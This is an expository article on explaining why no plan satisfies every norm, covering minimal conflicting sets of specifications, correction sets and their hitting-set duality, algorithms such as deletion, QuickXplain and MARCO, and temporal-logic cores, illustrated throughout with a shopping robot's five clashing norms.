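# Explaining Why No Plan Satisfies Every Norm: Minimal Conflicting Sets of Specifications

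## When no plan keeps every rule

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A planner, which may be a standalone program or part of a robot, takes a description of a situation and the available actions, then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves its users' goal. Users often also set rules about how the agent may reach that goal, such as places to avoid, deadlines to meet and people not to disturb. Here, a norm is any rule the agent is supposed to keep, whether a prohibition, an obligation or an assigned task.

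*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes conflict between norms as the normal case in everyday life. Sometimes no plan can keep every norm, so the planner reports failure or the robot breaks a norm, and a person asks why. Listing every norm is a poor answer, because most of them may have nothing to do with the conflict. A narrower answer, from automated reasoning, is a set of norms that cannot all be kept together but could be if any one of them were removed. Computer scientists usually call such a set a minimal unsatisfiable subset. A shorter name is minimal conflict.

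### A robot in a shop

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, use a toy world called ShopWorld, in which a robot runs an errand for its owner. The robot can pick up the object on sale, put it down, buy it if it has the money, or leave the store. It has two norms, to come out with the object and not to shoplift. A few additions make the example more useful. Suppose the item costs 20, the robot's purse holds 10, and the robot also carries 15 of emergency money. Picking up, buying and leaving take one action each. The robot now has five norms:

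1. Leave with the item.
2. Never leave with an unpaid item.
3. Never use the emergency money.
4. Leave by the third action.
5. Help a customer, which takes three actions in the shop.

No plan keeps all five norms. To keep norms 1 and 2, the robot has to pay 20, but norm 3 leaves it with only 10. Removing any one of these three norms resolves the conflict. Without norm 1, the robot can leave without the item. Without norm 2, it can steal the item. Without norm 3, it has 25 to spend, so it can pay for the item and leave.

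Norms 4 and 5 conflict regardless of how much money the robot has. Helping the customer takes three actions, so the robot can leave on the fourth at the earliest, which misses Norm 4's deadline. Norm 4 is not part of the money conflict, because picking up, buying and leaving take exactly three actions, which meets the deadline.

Checking the norms two at a time would find the conflict between norms 4 and 5 but miss the one over the money, because any two of norms 1, 2 and 3 can be satisfied together. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the logician Lou Goble's definition, on which two things conflict when both are obligatory but they are not possible together. This definition works for pairs, but the conflict over the money requires one that covers sets of any size.

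### Plans, traces and temporal logic

Before a computer can find any of this, someone has to describe the problem exactly. A state records what is true at one moment: whether the robot is holding the item, whether it has bought it, whether it has left the store, and how much money it has. An action has preconditions and effects. The preconditions of buying are that the robot holds the item and has 20 to spend, and the effects are that the item counts as bought and the robot has 20 less. A plan is a sequence of actions, and carrying it out from the initial state produces a sequence of states called the trace. The plan "pick up, leave" has a trace of three states: the robot holds nothing, then it holds the item, then it holds the item outside the store without having bought it.

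A norm then becomes a statement about traces. The usual language for such statements is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which goes back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. It takes the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) and adds four operators for time:

- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- X φ, "next": φ holds at the next step.
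- φ U ψ, "until": φ keeps holding until ψ does, and ψ does hold at some point.

Kasenberg and colleagues write the robot's errand and its ban on shoplifting like this:

Norm 1: F(leftStore ∧ holding)

Norm 2: G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

Norm 1 requires the robot to be outside the store with the item at some point, and norm 2 forbids it from ever being outside with an item it has not bought. If the robot steals the item, its last state satisfies norm 1 and breaks norm 2. If it walks straight out without the item, it satisfies norm 2 and breaks norm 1. The deadline in norm 4 uses the "next" operator, X. The formula X leftStore ∨ XX leftStore ∨ XXX leftStore means that the robot is out of the store after one, two or three actions.

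"Until" needs more care. The formula ¬leftStore U bought (stay in the store until the item is bought) bans theft, but it also requires the robot to buy the item eventually, so leaving empty-handed becomes a violation too. With 10 in the purse, this formula alone would conflict with norm 3, with or without the errand. A small mistake in translation can therefore create a conflict that wasn't in the owner's rules.

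A norm or other requirement written in such a language is called a specification. Each formula above picks out the traces that comply with it, and none contains a symbol for "ought". Kasenberg and Scheutz leave that symbol out because in standard logics of obligation, a single conflict lets one infer that everything is obligatory, which is useless for an agent that constantly runs into conflicts.

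Pnueli's logic is defined over infinite traces, but the shopping trip ends when the robot leaves. Planning researchers often prefer a variant called LTLf, which applies the same operators to finite traces. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses LTLf for the goals that people give a planner during a dialogue.

### Three ways for rules to fail

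These formulas don't include prices, how much money is available or how long it takes to help somebody. So rules can fail in different ways, depending on whether the problem comes from the formulas, the circumstances or what other people do.

Suppose the owner adds a norm never to leave the store holding the item, G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding). This contradicts norm 1. The two norms are unsatisfiable together, meaning that no trace meets both, and more money would not help. The philosopher Charles Hamblin (1972), in *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, uses the word quandary for a circumstance in which a person cannot act without breaking a rule. He gives a real example from a parking lot, where one sign told drivers to leave their keys in the dash and another told them to remove the ignition key. He also observes that permissions never create a quandary. A pass that entitles its holder to go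 anywhere, and then denies admission to security areas, is inconsistent, yet a holder who stays out of those areas breaks no rule. The search for conflicts therefore only needs to consider rules that demand or forbid something.

The robot's five norms contain no such contradiction. There is a coherent trace in which the robot pays for the item, helps a customer and leaves within three steps, all without touching the emergency money, but no plan available to this robot produces it. The background facts, namely the initial state, the possible actions and their effects, rule it out. If the purse held 20, the robot could satisfy norms 1, 2 and 3 together.

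A clash with the facts can also arise partway through a plan. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines a situational conflict as a partial trace that can't be continued without breaking at least one rule. For example, if the robot has a full purse and only norms 1, 2 and 4 apply, it can satisfy all three at the start. If it uses its first action on a customer, it no longer can, because it still has three actions to perform and only two left before the deadline.

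Someone else can also make a rule impossible to keep. Say the purse is full and the deadline lifted, but another shopper is heading for the last item on the shelf. Many traces still comply, but the robot cannot guarantee any of them. Specifications are realizable when the agent can meet them whatever its environment does, within stated assumptions. The errand is realizable only on the assumption that the other shopper leaves the item alone. Kasenberg and Scheutz's own test case has a similar problem. A vacuum-cleaning robot must keep all rooms clean at all times, while a simulated human wanders between two rooms and makes a mess with probability 0.2 at each step. The rooms could all stay clean, but the robot cannot ensure that they do.

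Hamblin made nearly the same distinction in 1972. A set of rules is minimally quandary-free if it is possible for everyone to act so that no quandary arises. It is strategically quandary-free if each person has a strategy that avoids quandaries no matter what others do. In his example, a soldier promises to meet his girlfriend at six, and his commanding officer then orders him back by five. Once the order comes, the soldier must break one rule or the other. But not promising would have been a safe strategy, and Hamblin imagines a court martial telling him so.

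### Do clashing rules need rewriting?

Much of moral philosophy has treated every clash between rules as a drafting error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory allows no genuine dilemmas, and philosophers began to challenge this assumption only in the last sixty years or so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* explains that, under this assumption, a code that requires people both to keep promises and to prevent harm is inconsistent, because someone who has promised to return weapons to a person bent on violence cannot do both. The remedy is then to rank the principles or add exceptions until no such conflict remains.

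The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus thought this was a mistake about consistency. A set of sentences is consistent if they are all true in some possible circumstances; they need not all be true in every circumstance. Her 1980 paper "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" treats rules the same way. *Normative Inconsistency* (Payette, 2017) quotes its definition, on which a code is consistent if there is a possible world where every rule in it is "obeyable in all circumstances". Our world may not be one of these. "The circumstances of the world conspire against us," she wrote, and redrafting the code cannot prevent that. Even a code with a single principle can create a dilemma, since a person may owe the same thing to two others and be able to satisfy only one.

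The money conflict fits her account. All three norms are sensible, and the robot can keep them all on any trip with 20 in the purse. Marcus also thought people have a duty "to arrange our lives and institutions so as to minimize or avoid dilemmas". An owner can do this by putting more money in the purse next time, without changing the norms.

McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, grants that dilemmas do not prove inconsistency but doubts that this is much comfort. A defence lawyer must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The two duties never conflict if clients are always truthful, but knowing this does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath. McConnell argues that what really troubles people about dilemmas is that the rules no longer single out one action.

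Norms 4 and 5 show that this objection has force. They pass Marcus's test too, since in some possible world customers need only one action's worth of help. In the robot's actual shop they need three on every visit, and topping up the purse doesn't change that. Most designers would say the deadline was set wrong. So a clash that depends on the facts may be due to bad luck or bad drafting. By Marcus's argument, the clash alone doesn't show bad drafting, but a designer has to know how often those facts occur to tell which it is.

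### What a person wants to know

An unsatisfiable core is any subset of the specifications that cannot all hold together, given the facts of the situation. All five of the robot's norms form one. So do norms 1, 2, 3 and 4, although norm 4 is unnecessary there. A minimal conflict is a core that becomes satisfiable if any one of its members is removed. The robot has two, one among norms 1, 2 and 3 and the other between norms 4 and 5. The group of three is minimal even though it is larger than the pair, because removing any of its norms ends the conflict.

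A witness plan keeps every norm in a minimal conflict except one, which shows that the conflict depends on that norm. The theft is a witness plan for norm 2 because it breaks norm 2 and keeps the others in the conflict. When other agents are involved, the test is whether the norms are realizable rather than satisfiable, and the counterpart of a minimal conflict is a minimal unrealizable core.

Fouilhé and colleagues define the same notion for planning goals and call it a "minimal unsolvable subset". In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both fall in the evening, so those two goals form the minimal unsolvable subset, and shopping is not part of it.

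A correction set is a set of specifications whose removal lets the agent keep the rest. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would work. For the parent, dinner is one correction set and the match is another. The shopping robot has two separate conflicts, so giving up one norm is not enough. If it gives up norms 3 and 4, it can help the customer, pick up the item, pay with the help of the emergency money and leave on the sixth action. Giving up norm 5 as well would also work, but that set would not be minimal.

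These ideas explain why the robot could not keep all its norms, which is different from explaining why it broke a particular one. If the robot walks straight out of the shop, it breaks norms 1 and 5. Asked why it broke norm 1, it might truthfully reply that it could not keep norm 1 along with norms 2 and 3, but this does not explain why it gave up the item rather than the emergency money. The robot needs a ranking of its norms to explain that choice. In ShopWorld, the ban on shoplifting ranks above the errand. No ranking is needed to explain why the robot could not keep every norm. A robot willing to steal would face the same two conflicts but resolve one of them differently.

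Marcus drew the same distinction. Payette explains that she wrote "obeyable" rather than "obeyed" to separate failures that come from the agent's own will from failures forced by circumstances. She also held that a duty stays in force even when a person could not meet it. Likewise, a minimal conflict explains a violation without cancelling the norm, so the robot that comes home with nothing has still broken norm 1.

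People do seem to ask both kinds of question. Fouilhé and colleagues collected questions by interviewing the intended users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. When no plan achieves everything the user insists on, the user can ask "Why is the task unsolvable?", and the answer is the set of minimal conflicts. The user can also ask "How can I make the task solvable?", which is answered with correction sets. When a plan exists but leaves some goals out, the user can ask "Why are these goals not satisfied?", and the answer is the goals in the plan that prevent them.

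When no alternative exists, Kasenberg and colleagues' explanation program reports only that "it was impossible", which answers none of these questions. According to a footnote, the program does not look for what in the environment is responsible. An explanation that named norms 1, 2 and 3 but left out the price and the amount in the purse would also be incomplete, because those norms do not conflict when the purse holds 20.

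## Smallest conflicting sets and smallest repairs

With only five norms, a person can find the robot's two conflicts by thinking about money and time. A program has only a solver or planner that takes a set of specifications, adds the background facts, and reports whether any plan satisfies every specification. The standard methods for finding conflicts and repairs run this check on one subset after another, and they differ mainly in which subsets they pick.

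### Minimal is not the same as smallest

Say that a set of specifications fails if no plan keeps all its members, and succeeds otherwise. Adding a specification to a failing set never makes it succeed, because an extra demand can only rule out plans. A test that behaves like this is monotone. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, gives a definition for any property p of the subsets of a finite set, where p(X) is 1 if X has the property and 0 if not:

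p(∅) = 0, and if X ⊆ Y then p(X) ≤ p(Y).

Here the property is failure. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (Marques-Silva and Janota, 2014) gives having an odd number of members as an example of a property that isn't monotone.

Real rulebooks contain exceptions that break this pattern. Suppose the owner adds a sixth item to the list, "the deadline does not apply when the robot helps a customer". This would end the clash between norms 4 and 5, so a failing set would start to succeed. Methods that rely on monotonicity can give wrong results on such a list. Writing the exception into norm 4 itself fixes this, because every item on the list then only demands or forbids something.

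Let N be the set of all specifications. A minimal conflict is a failing subset U such that U∖{c} (U without c) succeeds for every member c. A correction set is a subset R such that N∖R succeeds, and it is minimal if putting any one member back makes the rest fail again. Both definitions involve only one member at a time, which is enough because of monotonicity. Any smaller subset of U lies inside some U∖{c}, so if all of those succeed, every smaller subset does too. None of this depends on what is being tested, so it also holds for minimal unrealizable cores.

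The background facts are never dropped. Marques-Silva and Janota call such constraints "hard" and those that can be dropped "soft". If the facts are inconsistent on their own, say because the model puts the robot both inside and outside the shop at the start, the only minimal conflict is the empty set. An engineer who gets that answer should look for the mistake in the model, because the conflict exists even without any norms.

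The robot's five norms have 32 subsets, of which eleven fail, and only the two conflicts over money and time are minimal. Those two differ in size by one norm, but the gap can be wider for repairs. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, use this set of six clauses:

x₁, ¬x₁, ¬x₁ ∨ x₂, ¬x₂, ¬x₁ ∨ x₃, ¬x₃

The minimal conflicts are {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 5, 6}. Dropping clause 1 resolves all three. Dropping clauses 2, 3 and 5 also works, and that set is minimal too, because restoring any of the three brings back a conflict. A user given the larger repair loses three clauses when dropping one would have been enough.

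### Conflicts and repairs determine each other

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, and vice versa.

For the robot, this means that a minimal repair takes one norm from {1, 2, 3} and one from {4, 5}. There are six ways to do it:

- {1, 4}: help the customer and leave late without the item.
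- {1, 5}: leave on time without the item and without helping.
- {2, 4}: help the customer, then steal the item.
- {2, 5}: steal the item and leave on time.
- {3, 4}: help the customer, then pay with the emergency money and leave late.
- {3, 5}: pay with the emergency money and leave on time, without helping.

Liffiton and Sakallah do this calculation by multiplying out brackets. Each conflict becomes a bracket, and each product is a repair:

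(1 ∨ 2 ∨ 3)(4 ∨ 5) = 14 ∨ 15 ∨ 24 ∨ 25 ∨ 34 ∨ 35

Starting from the repairs instead gives back the conflicts:

(1 ∨ 4)(1 ∨ 5)(2 ∨ 4)(2 ∨ 5)(3 ∨ 4)(3 ∨ 5) = (1 ∨ 45)(2 ∨ 45)(3 ∨ 45) = 123 ∨ 45

The proof assumes that the background facts are consistent. Let R be any set of specifications. If R misses some minimal conflict U, then N∖R contains U, so N∖R fails and R is not a correction set. Conversely, if R is not a correction set, then N∖R fails. Since N∖R is finite, we can keep removing members as long as the rest still fails, and we end with a minimal conflict that R misses. So the correction sets are exactly the sets that hit every minimal conflict, and the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

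The other half works the same way. If a set U misses some minimal correction set R, then U lies inside N∖R, which succeeds, so U succeeds too. Conversely, if U succeeds, then N∖U is a correction set and contains a minimal one, which U misses. So the failing sets are exactly the sets that hit every minimal correction set, and the minimal failing sets are the minimal sets that do so.

The result comes from work on faulty machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, looked for the smallest sets of broken components that would explain a machine's behaviour. He found them by choosing at least one component from every set whose components could not all be working. He pointed out that the method hardly depends on the logic used to describe the machine, which is why it carries over to norms. His algorithm contained an error, which Russell Greiner later found and corrected.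 Rodler cites the error as a reason to publish full proofs.

The duality makes precise what it means for a norm to be irrelevant. A minimal hitting set contains only elements that appear in at least one of the sets it has to hit. So a norm that belongs to no minimal conflict belongs to no minimal correction set either, and giving it up never helps. If the owner had a sixth norm against blocking the aisle, and the robot could keep it on every one of the six repairs above, that norm would appear in neither list.

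Each norm in a minimal repair therefore also has its own justification. If R is minimal, then for each member c, some conflict contains c but no other member of R. Otherwise c could be restored. In the repair {3, 4}, norm 3 is given up because of the money conflict and norm 4 because of the time conflict.

Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery*, build a system around this property. Their program infers diagrams of cause and effect from data, using statistical tests of whether two quantities are related. With limited data, these tests can contradict each other. The program assigns a penalty to discarding each test result, finds the correction set with the lowest total penalty, and justifies discarding each result by citing a conflict. A user who objects can insist on a result or raise the penalty for discarding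 it, and the program solves the problem again.

The same could be done for the robot. Suppose the penalties for giving up norms 1 to 5 are 10, 100, 3, 2 and 4. The repair with the lowest total penalty is {3, 4}, at 5. If the owner replies that the emergency money is off limits, norm 3 becomes hard and the best repair is {1, 4}, at 12. Russo and colleagues prove that the revised answer respects the objection, but not that the resulting diagram is true.

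An example from Russo and colleagues also shows how easily a core can be mistaken for a minimal conflict. The example has four test results: education and occupation are related, they are unrelated once income is held fixed, occupation and income are unrelated, and education and income are related. No diagram fits all four, but their argument for this uses only the first three. Any two of those three can hold together, so the three form a minimal conflict without the fourth.

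### Deletion

The simplest way to find a minimal conflict is deletion, which starts with a failing set and takes out each norm in turn to test the rest. If the rest still fails, the norm stays out for good; otherwise it goes back in. After every norm has been tested once, the norms that remain are a minimal conflict.

The answer can depend on the order:

| Test | From norm 1 upwards | From norm 5 downwards |
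|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3, 4, 5} fails: drop 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} fails: drop 5 |
| 2 | {3, 4, 5} fails: drop 2 | {1, 2, 3} fails: drop 4 |
| 3 | {4, 5} fails: drop 3 | {1, 2} succeeds: keep 3 |
| 4 | {5} succeeds: keep 4 | {1, 3} succeeds: keep 2 |
| 5 | {4} succeeds: keep 5 | {2, 3} succeeds: keep 1 |
| Result | {4, 5} | {1, 2, 3} |

So one owner learns that the deadline is too tight and another learns that there isn't enough money, although the robot, the norms and the shop are the same. Both answers are correct, but if the order is just the order in which somebody typed the norms, which answer an owner gets is accidental. An owner who extends the deadline after getting the first answer will find that the robot still can't comply. Liffiton and Sakallah compare reporting one conflict to "pointing to a single hole to explain why a sieve doesn't hold water".

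Deletion is correct because of monotonicity. The procedure retains a norm c only after finding that some plan satisfies the current set without c. The final set is a subset of the current set, so the same plan satisfies the final set without c. If the solver returns each plan it finds, this plan serves as the witness plan for c, and no further test is needed. In the right-hand column, the fourth test checks whether any plan satisfies norms 1 and 3, and the solver returns the theft.

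The same procedure can find a repair. The program starts with all five norms suspended and restores them one at a time, suspending a norm again if restoring it makes the restored set fail. Going from norm 1 to norm 5, it restores 1, 2 and 4 but has to suspend 3 and 5 again, which gives the repair {3, 5}. Going from norm 5 to norm 1 gives {1, 4}. Restoring the norms in order of importance, with the most important first, gives the repair that a strict ranking would choose.

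### QuickXplain

Deletion needs n tests for n norms, however small the conflict is. With a thousand norms and a clash among three, nearly all the tests would go on discarding irrelevant norms one by one. QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, tries to discard them in bulk:

1. Split the list into two halves and test the first half alone.
2. If the first half fails, discard the whole second half and continue inside the first.
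3. If the first half succeeds, the conflict needs something from the second half. Search the second half while treating the whole first half as background. Call the result X₂.
4. Then search the first half with only X₂ as background. Call the result X₁. The answer is X₁ ∪ X₂.

Each search splits its list in the same way. When only one norm is left and it is necessary for the conflict, the search returns it.

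For the robot's norms, the first half is {1, 2, 3}. This set fails, so QuickXplain drops norms 4 and 5 after one test. The set {1, 2} succeeds, so norm 3 is needed. The set {3} also succeeds, so at least one of norms 1 and 2 is needed too. Then {1, 3} succeeds, so norm 2 is needed, and {2, 3} succeeds, so norm 1 is needed. QuickXplain takes five tests, the same number as deletion. With the norms in their usual order, it returns the money conflict, whereas deletion from norm 1 upwards returned the time conflict.

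Rodler's example has eight elements and two minimal conflicts, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}. The sets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, …, 6} succeed and {1, …, 7} fails, so 7 is needed and 8 is not. {1, 2, 3, 4, 7} still fails, so one test removes both 5 and 6. Next, {7} and {1, 2, 7} succeed. {1, 2, 3, 7} also succeeds, so 4 is needed, and {1, 2, 4, 7} succeeds, so 3 is needed. Finally, {3, 4, 7} fails, which removes 1 and 2. This takes nine tests, one more than deletion would use.

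So halving doesn't help on short lists, but it does when a long list contains a small conflict. Junker's bound for finding a conflict of k members among n is about 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k tests. For a conflict of three norms among a thousand, that is 56 tests, compared with a thousand for deletion. But if half of the thousand norms belong to the conflict, the bound is 2,000, so deletion is safer.

*Extracting MUCs from Constraint Networks* compares deletion with two other methods. The first, insertion, adds constraints one at a time to an empty set until the set can't be satisfied. The last constraint added must belong to a conflict, so the program keeps it and starts again. This takes on the order of n·k tests. The second method finds that last constraint by binary search, which reduces the number of tests to the order of k·log n.

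Joining X₁ and X₂ gives a minimal set, though this is not obvious because the program finds them against different backgrounds. Rodler reports that even professors who specialise in algorithms have trouble seeing why QuickXplain works, and published a proof sixteen years after the algorithm appeared. The main step is to assume that a smaller part of X₁ ∪ X₂ fails and derive a contradiction. If that part lacked a member of X₁, it would still fail with all of X₂ added back, so X₁ would not have been minimal given X₂. If it lacked a member of X₂, it would still fail with the whole first half added, so X₂ would not have been minimal given the first half.

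### Listing every conflict

An owner who wants to fix the shop permanently needs to know about both conflicts. Running deletion in many different orders might find them, but it would find the same conflicts repeatedly and would never show that the list is complete. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) solves this with an algorithm named MARCO, which records the subsets it has already classified.

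The record, which they call the map, is itself a logical formula. It has one true-or-false variable per norm, so each solution of the formula picks out a subset whose status is still unknown. MARCO repeats four steps:

1. Find a solution of the map. The subset it picks out is the seed.
2. Test whether the seed succeeds.
3. If it fails, shrink it to a minimal conflict, by deletion, QuickXplain or any other method. If it succeeds, grow it until no further norm fits.
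4. Add a clause to the map. A conflict rules out all the sets that contain it, because they fail too. A successful set rules out all its subsets, because they succeed too.

The search ends when the map has no solutions left. Kabir and Meel (2025), in *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, describe MARCO as looking for seeds that are as large as possible. On the robot's norms, with deletion from norm 1 upwards as the shrinking method, the run could go like this:

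| Round | Seed | Test | Found | New clause in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | fails | conflict {4, 5} | ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ |
| 2 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | fails | conflict {1, 2, 3} | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |
| 3 | {1, 2, 4} | succeeds | repair {3, 5} | x₃ ∨ x₅ |
| 4 | {1, 2, 5} | succeeds | repair {3, 4} | x₃ ∨ x₄ |
| 5 | {1, 3, 4} | succeeds | repair {2, 5} | x₂ ∨ x₅ |
| 6 | {1, 3, 5} | succeeds | repair {2, 4} | x₂ ∨ x₄ |
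| 7 | {2, 3, 4} | succeeds | repair {1, 5} | x₁ ∨ x₅ |
| 8 | {2, 3, 5} | succeeds | repair {1, 4} | x₁ ∨ x₄ |

The first round takes six tests, one for the seed and five for shrinking it. The second takes five. The other rounds take one each, because those seeds are already as large as a successful set can be. That makes 17 tests for 32 subsets. The first eleven find both conflicts, and the remaining six show that there is no third. A user can therefore stop early but won't know whether the list is complete.

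In general, the number of rounds equals the number of minimal conflicts plus the number of minimal repairs. Liffiton and Sakallah's earlier program, CAMUS, finds all the minimal repairs first and then computes the conflicts as their hitting sets. If 20 norms form ten separate clashing pairs, there are only ten minimal conflicts but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal repairs, because each repair contains one norm from every pair. CAMUS would have to find all 1,024 repairs before reporting its first conflict, whereas MARCO can report one in its first round. The example also suggests that when clashes are separate, the list of conflicts is a much better summary for a person to read than the list of repairs.

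### How hard it can get

Listing every minimal conflict can be infeasible even for a modest number of norms. No minimal conflict contains another, so by Sperner's theorem, n norms have at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) minimal conflicts, the number of ways to choose half of the norms (rounded down). This bound is 10 for five norms and 184,756 for 20.

Ordinary rules can reach the bound. A robot with 20 one-hour tasks and a nine-hour shift can complete any nine tasks but not ten, so every group of ten is a minimal conflict, and there are 184,756 such groups. The problem is simply that the robot has time for only nine tasks, but no single minimal conflict conveys this well, and the full list would obscure it.

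Finding one minimal conflict is much easier. For propositional clauses, Kabir and Meel place the problem in FP^NP, which means that a program can solve it in polynomial time if it can put questions to a satisfiability solver and each answer counts as a single step. Deletion, for example, uses one question per clause. Each question may still be hard, since satisfiability is NP-complete, so the time these programs take in practice has to be measured by experiment.

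Checking a minimal conflict means verifying that every member is needed and that the whole set cannot be satisfied. The first can be shown with one solution for each member that satisfies all the others, and these solutions can be checked quickly. The second requires ruling out every possible solution, and no known method always yields a short proof. Problems that combine one task of each kind form the class DP. Christos Papadimitriou and David Wolfe proved in 1988 that recognising a minimal conflict among propositional clauses is DP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class. In the robot's case, an owner can see from three witness plans that none of the three norms is superfluous, but has to follow an argument or trust the solver for the claim that no plan keeps all three.

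Finding the smallest hitting set is hard even when all the conflicts are known. Liffiton and Sakallah note that deciding whether some set of k norms includes at least one from every conflict is NP-complete. But a minimal hitting set is easy to find by starting with all the norms and dropping any that aren't needed, which is a practical reason why most programs compute minimal sets instead.

### Repealing a norm from a legal code

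Logicians who study law found the same structure before Reiter did. In a 1981 paper on hierarchies of regulations, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson examined derogation, the removal of a norm from a code. Deleting a norm's text may not remove the norm, because the remaining norms can still imply it.

Suppose a shop has three rules: (1) robots may not enter the stockroom, (2) nobody may enter it without gloves, and (3) robots may not wear gloves. The manager wants to let robots in and repeals rule 1, but rules 2 and 3 together still keep them out. Implying the ban is a monotone property, since adding rules never removes an implication. The minimal sets that imply the ban are {1} and {2, 3}, so by the duality the minimal repeals are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The instruction to lift the ban doesn't settle which repeal the manager meant. Alchourrón and Makinson proposed resolving such ambiguities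 by ranking the regulations.

Makinson later worked with Leendert van der Torre on input/output logic, which represents a conditional norm as a pair (a, x), read as "given a, it ought to be that x". The input describes the situation, and the output is the set of obligations that follow from it. When the obligations clash, the constrained version of the logic uses the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with given constraints, which are the sets that remain after a minimal repair. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, traces the technique to theories of belief change, the field that grew out of work like Alchourrón and Makinson's.

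Steen illustrates it with a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. You ought to help your neighbour. If you help, you ought to say that you are coming. If you don't help, you ought not to say so. In fact, you don't help. In the versions of the logic that reuse outputs as inputs, the three norms together require both that you say you are coming and that you don't say so.

Which norms conflict depends on what else they must be consistent with. If the obligations only have to be consistent with each other, all three norms form a single minimal conflict, and dropping any one of them is a repair. If they must also be consistent with the fact that you don't help, the duty to help conflicts with that fact on its own, so it is the only minimal conflict, and setting it aside is the only minimal repair. That leaves the sensible advice not to say that you are coming. Steen adds that the duty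 to help is still in force in principle, much as Marcus held.

Steen's program reduces reasoning in these logics to a series of satisfiability tests. For versions of the logic that allow reasoning by cases, it uses minimal conflicts to derive obligations, even when the norms themselves don't clash. Suppose a customer is either lost or ill, and a robot ought to show lost customers the exit and call staff for ill ones. The robot can't tell which norm applies, but it ought to do one or the other. To find such obligations, the program adds the negation of every norm's condition to the facts and lists the minimal conflicts. "Lost or ill", "not lost" and "not ill" form one, which shows that at least one of the two norms must apply.

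For clashing norms, Steen gives a simple procedure that starts with the full set and replaces each failing set with all its subsets that have one norm fewer. In the worst case, it tests all 2ⁿ subsets of n norms. As printed, it can return sets that are too small. If there are three norms and only 1 and 2 clash, it returns {1} and {2} as well as the correct answers {1, 3} and {2, 3}. MARCO avoids this by ruling out the subsets of every successful set it finds. Steen presents the procedure mainly as an illustration and suggests enumerating minimal correction sets as a more efficient alternative.

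When there are several largest consistent sets, an agent can decide what it ought to do by collecting the obligations from all of them (the "credulous" answer) or by keeping only what they have in common (the "skeptical" answer). Neither helps the shopping robot much. Each of its five norms is in at least one of the six sets, but none is in all of them, so the robot would be bound by all five norms again under the credulous answer and by none of the five as they stand under the skeptical one. A ranking of the norms can narrow the choice, and Steen's reduction also covers versions of the logic that use a ranking.

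## Conflicts among rules about time

The methods for finding minimal conflicts rely on a test that reports whether any plan keeps a given set of norms. Rules about time make this test harder, because an agent can postpone a task forever without there being any one moment at which it breaks the norm. Suppose a robot has to tidy the stockroom at some point, must not tidy while a customer is waiting, and works in a shop where somebody is always waiting:

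F tidy

G (waiting → ¬tidy)

G waiting

No trace satisfies all three formulas. But however long the robot goes without tidying, it hasn't yet broken a norm, because it might tidy later. A program that only checked longer and longer openings of traces would therefore never find the conflict. To find it, a program has to prove that the robot will never get a chance to tidy.

Testing whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it takes. Recognising a minimal conflict is also PSPACE-complete, as Schuppan (2015) notes in *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution*. Checking minimality does not put the problem in a harder complexity class, because a program can test one subset after another and reuse the same memory.

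LTLf satisfiability is also PSPACE-complete. *Computing Syntax Tree-based Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf Formulas* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) limits the length of the trace, which makes the test NP-complete. But a limit that is too low produces false conflicts. For example, a program that allowed the shopping robot at most six states would report a conflict among norms 1 (leave with the item), 2 (never leave with an unpaid item) and 5 (help a customer). The robot can keep all three by using the emergency money, but picking up, buying, helping and leaving take six actions, so the trace needs seven states.

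### Which part of a rule matters

A minimal conflict made of whole rules can still contain a lot of irrelevant material. Suppose one rule is to keep the door shut and the lights on at all times, and another is to open the door at some point:

G (doorShut ∧ lightsOn)

F ¬doorShut

Both rules belong to the conflict, but the lights are irrelevant to it. Schuppan's cores show this because they are built from the formula's syntax tree, which has the whole formula at its root, an operator at each branching point and the basic propositions as leaves. For each node, Schuppan's program determines whether its proof of the conflict depends on the part of the formula below that node and, if not, replaces that part with a constant. Here the first rule becomes G (doorShut ∧ TRUE), which simplifies to G doorShut.

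The constant that replaces a part of a rule must weaken the rule, so it is TRUE for a part under an even number of negations and FALSE for a part under an odd number. For example, "waiting → ¬tidy" means "¬waiting ∨ ¬tidy", so replacing "waiting" with FALSE leaves a rule that every plan satisfies. Since every replacement weakens the formula, failure is still monotone, and deletion works on parts of rules as well as on whole norms. Fionda and colleagues instead replace a part with a new proposition, which can be true at some moments and false at others, so their program doesn't have to count negations.

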